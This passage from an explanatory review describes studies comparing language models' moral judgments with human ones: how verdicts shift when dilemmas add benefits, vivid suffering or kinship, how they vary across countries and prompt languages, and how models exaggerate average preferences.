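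Some of the altered descriptions were absurd, such as one about closing a lift door before an elderly mosquito could get in. People disagreed more about most of the altered descriptions than about the originals, so their average would have been harder for even a good model to match. The models were also small or old by current standards, and today's best models would probably distinguish shaving from shaming. The result is therefore better evidence of how a model can fail than of how often current models do. It also doesn't reproduce the problem of the frozen brain, since people could apply their existing values to these actions once they had read the descriptions properly.

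### Changes that ought to matter

A good judge should ignore the weather but respond to morally relevant facts. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether models respond to the same facts as people do. They started with 302 dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule for a good reason, for instance by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then made one of three changes. They spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned strangers into family. For each change they measured

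shift = P(break the rule | changed dilemma) − P(break the rule | original)

Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people shifted by similar amounts. Changing strangers to family members shifted people most, by 12.2 points, and spelling out the benefits shifted them least, by 8.3, whereas most models responded most strongly to the benefits.

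Agreement with people on the original dilemmas also poorly predicted whether a model's answers would shift on the same dilemmas as people's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human answer in half of the 20 dilemmas, but its shifts when strangers became family correlated with people's at only 0.09. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, matched only 35 percent of the answers, yet its shifts in response to vivid suffering correlated with people's at 0.61. With 20 dilemmas, correlations below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, so these comparisons between models are rough.

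Two judges may agree on a set of examples and still give different weight to kinship or suffering, as with a and b in the scoring rule for the frozen brain. They will then disagree when a new case combines those considerations differently. Testing how their verdicts shift as a consideration varies can reveal the difference in weights before such a case arises, but only if someone has thought to vary that consideration.

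### Countries and languages

People in different countries draw some of these boundaries in different places. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou et al., 2025) compared models with two international surveys. One covers 19 behaviours, such as divorce and cheating on taxes, in 55 countries, and the other covers eight in 39 countries. For most models, the researchers measured how much more likely the model was to continue a sentence about a country and a behaviour with "always justifiable" than with "never justifiable", and did the same with similar pairs of phrases.

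The results varied widely. Gemma-9's scores correlated with the two surveys at 0.44 and 0.57, while those of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 correlated at −0.33 and −0.60. GPT-4o did considerably better than the older and smaller models, but the researchers had asked it directly for a number, which may be an easier way to measure what a model has learned. Each correlation also covers all countries and behaviours together, so a model could do fairly well if it had learned which behaviours people in most countries condemn but not how the countries differ.

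*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also found that the moral considerations that predict a model's verdicts change with the language of the prompt, and that the pattern only partly matches known differences between cultures. Adaptation to users therefore doesn't fully explain the variation, and some users probably get a different verdict for reasons unrelated to their values.

Models can also reproduce an average human preference but exaggerate it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this result in repetitions of the Moral Machine experiment, in which participants choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Larger models came close to people's overall preferences, but applied those preferences almost without exception where people's answers were mixed.

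Russo and colleagues found the same tendency in personal dilemmas and tried two ways of reducing it. Telling a model to answer as someone of a particular age and gender didn't help. Giving it values that people often mention when they discuss that kind of dilemma improved the match with the spread of human verdicts by 64.3 percent. The models could evidently apply a wider range of values than they used on their own, but someone first had to collect those values from people, which isn't possible for a kind of case that people haven't discussed yet.
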